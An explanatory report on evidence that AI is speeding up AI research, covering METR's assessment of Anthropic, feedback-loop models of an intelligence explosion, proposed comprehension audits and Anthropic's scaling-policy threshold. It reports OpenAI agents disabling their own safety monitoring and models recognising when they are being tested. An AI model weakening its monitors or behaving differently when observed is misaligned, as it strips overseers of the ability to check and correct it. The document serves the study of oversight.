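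A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. If models normally gain 14 points a year and one unusually good model adds 6 more, that year's gain is about 1.4 times the usual one, even if the next year's gain is 14 again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his Substack, thezvi, that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the data as a jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the trend. Anthropic gave METR scores for three newer internal models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks these scores rule out that explanation. They do make it less likely, but three models is a small sample.

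METR lists further reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks with checkable answers, where agents also do their best research. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much models' real-world impact was growing. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most came to believe that the pace had about doubled.

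### Compute, AI and other causes

The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is more computing power. Anthropic was already training each new model with far more compute than the last, so steady growth in compute contributed to the earlier pace too. If compute rose fourfold a year in both periods, it would add about the same number of index points per year in each. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR saw figures for training compute in many areas and is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. This finding does not cover compute for experiments or for running agents, and Anthropic may have given its researchers much more compute for those uses.

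METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If this is a share of the extra pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Outsiders can see only part of the reasoning behind this figure. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Staff said that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though they saw signs that it soon might. But Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration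 to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 percent figure, which is an informed guess by people with unusually good access.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public August risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

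### What twelvefold productivity is worth

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they deserve little weight by themselves. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

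Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published when staff's estimate of their productivity gain was still fourfold, is sceptical too. It asks what question Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering. It adds that Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out of its system cards if it doesn't think they are very informative.

Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain in productivity can be consistent with a twofold gain in the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better software. Suppose each used to provide half. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to contribute three times as much (1.5 instead of 0.5) for the total to double. If software used to provide two thirds of the progress, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much.

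Software progress in turn depends on both labour and the compute researchers need to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes that software is progressing two to three times faster, which requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it the labour speed-up might now be about ten times. By this Cotra means that researchers do ten days of work in one day, which helps a company more than having ten times as many researchers would.

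Ten is close to the 12 that staff report, but the agreement is a weak test. If software used to provide half of the progress, an overall acceleration of 1.3 implies that labour is 2.6 times as fast, and one of 3 implies 25 times. METR would not be surprised by either acceleration, so a staff average of four would also have fitted its findings. The same reasoning does show that a large self-reported gain is compatible with models improving only twice as fast.

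### A loop that speeds up or slows down

Let A stand for the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of computing power. In the simplest model of the feedback, A grows as

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

where c sets the general speed and e is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^e. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is 2^e times what it was, so the next doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long.

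| e | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.2 | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

When e is zero, software improves at a constant exponential rate. When e is −0.2, it still improves, but each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. When e is 0.2, each doubling takes only 0.87 times as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first. If the first doubling took six months, the whole series would take less than four years.

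Software can't improve infinitely, so the formula must break down at some point. That is not very reassuring if it breaks down late, because ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. When Good predicted an intelligence explosion, he in effect assumed that e is positive.

### What decides the sign of e

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive e from two quantities that economists use to study research. The paper's long list of co-authors includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. It starts from

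dA/dt = A^(1−β) L^λ

where L is research labour. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets with more labour, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software adds research labour. If a company's models need half as much computing power, it can run twice as many of them to do research. L is then proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation gives e = λ − β. The feedback speeds up if each improvement adds more than enough labour to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

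Chan and colleagues average estimates for three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so e is 0.39. When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, which halves the pace of progress, but labour also doubles, which multiplies the pace by 2.6. Progress is then about 1.3 times as fast. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that the pace would be ten times today's after about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

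These estimates are uncertain. An explosion requires the ratio λ/β to be above one, and the central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But in two of the three, the 90 percent credible interval extends well below one, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from compute, which would make the estimated ratio too high. Omitting gains from post-training and better tools, as most estimates do, would make it too low.

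The value for λ also looks odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although, as Chan and colleagues mention, researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would be the same, but e would be only about 0.2 and the acceleration would be much gentler.

Full automation is a strong assumption too, since people still do much of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do without it. They ask when progress would accelerate even if a company added no more people or training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model,

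e = x + yz − 1

Here x is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when software gets 1 percent better but AI's capability stays the same. In most industries x is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. Making software 1 percent better also makes AI z percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by y percent.

Suppose x is 0.2 and z is 0.5. If y is 1.2, e is −0.2 and progress slows down. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and y rises to 2, e becomes 0.2 and progress speeds up. So e can become positive while companies keep developing models in much the same way, because the models help more. It can also become negative again if something that AI can't supply starts to limit the research.

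Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

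The paper first appeared in July, months before METR's assessment. Anthropic's staff now report twice the productivity they reported with Mythos 5. If the newer internal model is five points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, that rise is just enough to meet the condition. If it is eight points ahead, the rise is about 9 percent per point, the same as the old figure. This is a rough indication at best, because the evidence for the doubling comes from Slack polls.

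### What METR's figure says about e

We cannot tell from an acceleration of 1.9 whether e is positive. The index is roughly logarithmic, so models gain points steadily when the software and computing power behind them grow exponentially. If models gain twice as many points a year, that growth rate has roughly doubled. This can happen because A has risen and e is positive, or because something has raised c.

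Suppose that coding agents double c once and that e is −0.2. Progress is at first twice as fast as before. Each doubling of A then takes 15 percent longer than the last, so after five doublings progress has returned to its original pace. Someone who measured the pace in the first few months would find that it had nearly doubled, entirely because of AI, even though the loop was already slowing down.

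Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same point more generally. He uses the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above one, the effects of each improvement grow over successive rounds of development, and if it is below one, they fade. Raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Conversely, feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

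Calculating e from METR's figure requires assuming how much of the acceleration came from A, which is the hardest question. If c had stayed the same, and the pace had doubled while A doubled five times, then 2^(5e) would equal 2 and e would be 0.2. But during the year Anthropic also hired people, bought chips and ran many more agents. If these additions caused half of the acceleration, multiplying the pace by 1.4, e would be 0.1. If they caused all of it, e would be zero, and if they also had to make up for ideas getting harder to find, e would be negative.

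METR's finding that AI causes most of the acceleration doesn't solve this problem, because a company can get more research out of AI by running more copies or by building a better model. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how fast algorithms have improved and how the company divides its spending between people, experiments and agents. Anthropic's redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

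The figure in METR's assessment still makes it less likely that AI has sped up coding but left overall progress unchanged, which would be good reason to think that the feedback was weak. The figure is also consistent with y having risen in the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What could slow the loop down

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 90 percent of the research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by

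1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

The tenth of the work that AI doesn't do used to take a tenth of the time and now takes more than half. Even if AI did the other 90 percent instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast.

That limit rises with the share of work AI can do. If AI speeds up 99 percent of the work a hundredfold, research goes about 50 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes this kind of bottleneck, but they say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Choosing research directions will probably be one of them, given how poorly agents did at open-ended research.

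Compute for experiments may be a harder limit because better agents can't simply create more of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. An AI company is probably between these two cases, since a better researcher can design smaller experiments and discard bad ideas sooner.

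Whether software alone could drive an explosion depends largely on whether small experiments reveal what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other improvements matter only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, helps far more when a company has a lot of training compute.

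Some steps also take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and a company can't learn how the finished model behaves before the run ends, however many agents it has. It can keep improving an existing model through post-training instead, though nobody knows how far that can go. Text from the internet may also become too scarce after 2028 to support even today's pace. Synthetic data can help in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the results, but progress in a field like biology may still have to wait for laboratory experiments.

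The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term "lossy self-improvement" for a feedback loop that is real but loses part of each gain to this kind of friction. If, for example, each improvement led to another 80 percent as large, one point of progress would eventually grow to about five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) and level off. AI would still be improving AI, but there would be no explosion. If each improvement led to another 110 percent as large, the gains would grow without limit. The dispute therefore depends on how large the losses are, and knowing that they exist isn't enough to settle it.

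METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is probably its most worrying finding. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

### Forecasts of a runaway pace

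Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz likewise writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

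Other forecasts are slower. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and find that it could do research projects several months long by mid-2028. In February, Thomas Kwa presented a simple model in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research. It predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. These dates aren't all for the same event, and Kwa's model is older than most of the evidence from this year.

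Todd's extrapolation looks especially fragile because the index has a sharp threshold. The tasks just below level 4 cross it first, and the remaining tasks may be much harder.

Cotra's reasoning also includes a factor that limits acceleration. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Suppose the old pace required research labour to double every year, and hiring was enough to provide this. Twice the pace would require labour to quadruple every year. If hiring continued as before, the help from AI would have to double every year to prevent a slowdown. Staff reported that it doubled in a few months, which would be more than enough, but that again depends on trusting the polls.

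Cunningham and colleagues raise a different doubt, which is that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills that make algorithms more efficient but much more slowly at most other valuable work. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to broader ones. So AI research could keep speeding itself up for a while before people in other fields noticed much difference. Politics and regulation could also slow the use of such systems, even if the technical conditions for an explosion were met.

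However, the sceptics' forecasts for 2026 have been poor. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The people who forecast a doubling may have been right partly by luck, but it would be odd to put more trust in forecasting models that predicted a much smaller effect.

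We should learn more in the coming year. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency used to double every 4.5 months. If Anthropic's now doubles every 2.25 months and e is 0.2, its pace will double again in about nine months, to four times the old pace. If the speed-up was a single boost and e is −0.2, the pace will fall back to its old level in about 15 months. A pace that stays at about twice the old level would be the hardest result to interpret, because Anthropic will keep adding chips, agents and staff, which could easily hide a slowdown in the feedback loop.

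## Comprehension audits and the limits of human review

If research goes twice as fast, people have half as long to understand each result before the next one builds on it. Agents write more code and run more experiments than people can review. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which quotes an employee who realises on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

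*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes similar remarks by two OpenAI employees. Daniel Selsam, a researcher, wrote that people were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read the output of another, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier.

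These remarks come from only a few people, and those who worry most are probably the most likely to speak up. But a person can easily approve work without understanding it, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for understanding directly, which they call a comprehension audit.

### Fewer comments per line

Outsiders can't see how carefully AI companies review their own code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 projects run by 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted the comments that people other than the author left on specific lines of code.

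The table leaves out accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in any one quarter. The figures for size and comments per pull request come from dividing the paper's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
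| Average lines in a reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, and Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers paid less attention. But most of the fall comes from longer pull requests, since comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people read closely, and reviewers may have less to add if an automated reviewer has already found the obvious faults. Still, someone who leaves one comment on 600 lines has probably read them less carefully than someone who leaves one or two on 370.

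The reviewed share fell from about half to 20 percent for the accounts that merged the most. It fell only to 44 percent among projects active throughout, so much of the drop comes from newer projects joining the data.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of the 239 reviewers who responded said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

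*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. After ten months, the company had nearly reached the goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company didn't revert a larger share of its changes or need more fixes after merging. This is the best evidence that companies can manage with less human review.

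### Learning less with an assistant

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects the learning of such skills. They recruited 52 developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

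Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

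How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four had it write everything, and they took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better developers may simply have asked better questions.

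An hour with an unfamiliar library is also very different from years of work at an AI company, where researchers already have the skills but may lose them. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a bigger loss than chat assistants, because people can delegate to an agent without thinking through a question, but their experiment didn't test this.

The basic result is not unusual, though. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate performance while their later performance without it stays the same or gets worse. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in skill, depending on whether AI replaces their practice or adds to it. Contests that ban AI help tell them apart,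 and a comprehension audit is meant to do the same for research staff.

### How an audit would work

The audit covers a "contribution", meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment. A single contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, including what agents did.

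Independent auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose contributions partly at random and partly because they are important or show signs of careless review. They study the code, the records and the results before telling the team. The team then has to attend a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice. Its members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to show that they understood the work when they approved it, and for each important aspect at least one of them must be able to answer. The required depth depends on the subject:

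| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, the process behind the work |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

The engineer in the invented grader example would have to explain why the grader gave two points for an exact figure even if nobody had checked it. But the lowest tier requires no more understanding of how models work than the field as a whole has, so a team could pass without being able to say why its model had started to mention goblins. Even engineers who knew the code thoroughly would not learn from it that a model had picked up a trait through subliminal learning.

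The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with required improvements, or a failure. A single critical gap means a failure. The team must then pause development of the contribution, and the company can't release or use any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals should face no punishment.

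Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, 45 audits are needed for a 90 percent chance. Audits on this scale can show that a company is generally losing track of its work, but they will usually miss any particular faulty contribution.

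### A fictional failure

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, so Bodkin and colleagues illustrate it with fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that fine-tunes a model in many ways, scores each version and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code. People reviewed every change, and all the automatic checks passed.

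The team lead explains the design well. The score combines accuracy, regression tests (which check that old abilities still work) and a safety filter. An auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, and the lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor then asks a colleague to point to the code that does this, and the colleague finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

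Some made-up scores show why this matters, if the program takes a simple average:

| Run | Accuracy | Regression tests | Safety filter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 82 | 88 | 83.3 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 90 | 84.0 |
| C | 78 | 78 | 92 | 82.7 |
| D, stopped early | 85 | 80 (filled in) | 90 (filled in) | 85.0 |

Run D wins, although nobody has tested whether it is safe. In the fictional case, the team doesn't know whether such a run has ever reached the queue. The team passes the audit on design but fails it on implementation, so the program can't send any more models to the queue until the team has found out whether such a run got there, corrected the code and shown that it understands the program.

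In the other case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he knows what he did and recognises the weakness when the auditor presses him. The team passes, with advice to analyse errors more rigorously. The audit is meant to measure understanding separately from scientific judgement, so a passing grade doesn't mean the conclusions are sound.

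### Review by another model

The obvious alternative is to have models review the code that people can't. Anthropic estimates that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, claude.ai, before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them would be a gain. But the estimate doesn't measure how many faults people catch that Claude would miss. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code that contained these bugs. Claude now writes most of the code, and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

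If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of faults, 9 percent get past both when their misses are independent, but 30 percent do when they have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case, because they share training data, design and reward signals. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has nothing to check the code against except the code itself.

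Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance if every question had three wrong options. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so using a reviewer model from another company may help less as models improve.

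*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on actual reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model caught 42.7 percent of the errors. When GPT-5.4 did one of the two reviews, the pair caught 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Claude balanced errors found against false alarms slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code, but much worse on the tutorials.

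The study is small, and Song could not check some of the records against the models' original output. According to the study's logs, Claude also planted the errors. A model can probably detect the kinds of errors it can insert on purpose, so the experiment may understate the problem. A reviewer from a different model family still seems worth having, especially for documents and experiment reports, but even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the planted errors.

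More automated review can also create work for people. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models sometimes report errors in correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. Someone who understands the code then has to work out which warnings are real, even though automated review was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

### Cost and coaching

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily manage. Finding auditors may be harder, because they need to know as much as the experts they question.

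The larger burden is the time staff need to understand their work well enough to pass. If this took an extra hour a day, a team of 100 would spend about 6,000 hours over the same three months. The team would recover some of that time by avoiding mistakes. But the gains from agents depend partly on people not reading everything, so a company that requires its staff to read everything will probably move more slowly than rivals that don't.

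Teams might also study for the audit at the last minute. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and Bodkin and colleagues hope that people will be more honest if they face no punishment. But a failed audit can stop a release, so the whole team still has a strong reason to hide what it doesn't know. Auditors will often struggle to tell recent study from earlier understanding, even with good records. Some studying would be welcome, because at least one person would then understand the work, but it would make the company's overall understanding look better than it is.

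The ban on AI would also need enforcing. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25 percent in the next pilot. These were paid participants working remotely, though, and cheating would be harder in a live conversation with an expert.

### Can tests replace understanding?

The strongest argument against audits is that people rely on plenty of code they have never read, as long as it passes its tests. Data from the company that He and colleagues studied support this to some extent, although the figures for reverts and later fixes include only faults that someone noticed. Customers complain when a software product breaks, but a faulty reward signal can go unnoticed because the resulting model may seem to work well.

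Tests also check only what someone thought to specify. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents on routine coding tasks had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Most programs run normally without a monitor, so an ordinary test would not detect a missing one. A developer can add a test for that safeguard, but only after realising that an agent might remove it.

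A complete specification would solve much of this problem, and some tasks have one. Anthropic's speed test on training code is an example, and hardly anyone needs to understand each optimisation there. For a grader that should reward good explanations, writing the specification is most of the difficulty, and anyone who can write it well already understands what the grader should do. It would make sense to concentrate audits on graders, training environments, data filters and safety tests, where a mistake can change the next model without causing an obvious failure.

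No one yet knows whether audits would catch such mistakes. The planned pilot would measure how often auditors agree with one another and how much time the audits take. If the auditors found few gaps, Bodkin and colleagues would not know whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to detect the gaps. Auditors could learn more by also examining contributions with known faults and checking whether the teams that missed the faults got lower grades.

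In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam supports outside oversight but argues that models increasingly recognise when people are testing or watching them, so tests reveal less and less about how they would behave unobserved. A team could understand every line of its training code and still face that problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing whether the staff understand what they are building.

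## Thresholds, reporting duties and proposed bans

AI companies mostly set their own limits on AI-driven research and decide when they have reached them. Anthropic's limit is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had reached that limit.

### Two years of progress in one

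Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

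In the policy's example of a doubled rate, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. To double that rate, a company would need to make two years' progress, a gain of about 81-fold, in a single year.

The July version also settled a case on which readers of the policy had disagreed. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI restores it to its old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but models improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this case, because the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the speedup from AI might keep offsetting each other.

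Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April, it clarified that the doubling referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In the July changelog, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From 1.97 to a forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the report's finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. It rated the risk from automated research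 as low. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, partly because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

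The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such measurements. A company this close to the threshold can justify saying either that it has reached it or that it hasn't, so the conclusion depends a lot on how carefully the company argues and who checks the argument.

METR had found Anthropic's argument weak in an earlier case. In its February report, the company concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 were a random sample and all had said that the model couldn't automate their work, as many as 17 percent of staff might have disagreed.

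METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research was fully automated. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

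By November, after reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold since the summer. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is going.

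Acting on a forecast makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so waiting for the trend means deciding too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are also among the material it removed from METR's assessment. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands relative to its policy.

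### What happens at the threshold

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. An outside expert must review its risk reports on these measures.

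The policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The first situation probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI reports rapid progress with its own agents. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their level of safety. That evidence would be hard to gather about companies that keep their best models secret.

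GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument for any one company, but if every company accepts it, nobody pauses. Anthropic acknowledges this by recommending stricter rules for the whole industry than it will follow alone, which it says governments or other third parties would be best placed to enforce.

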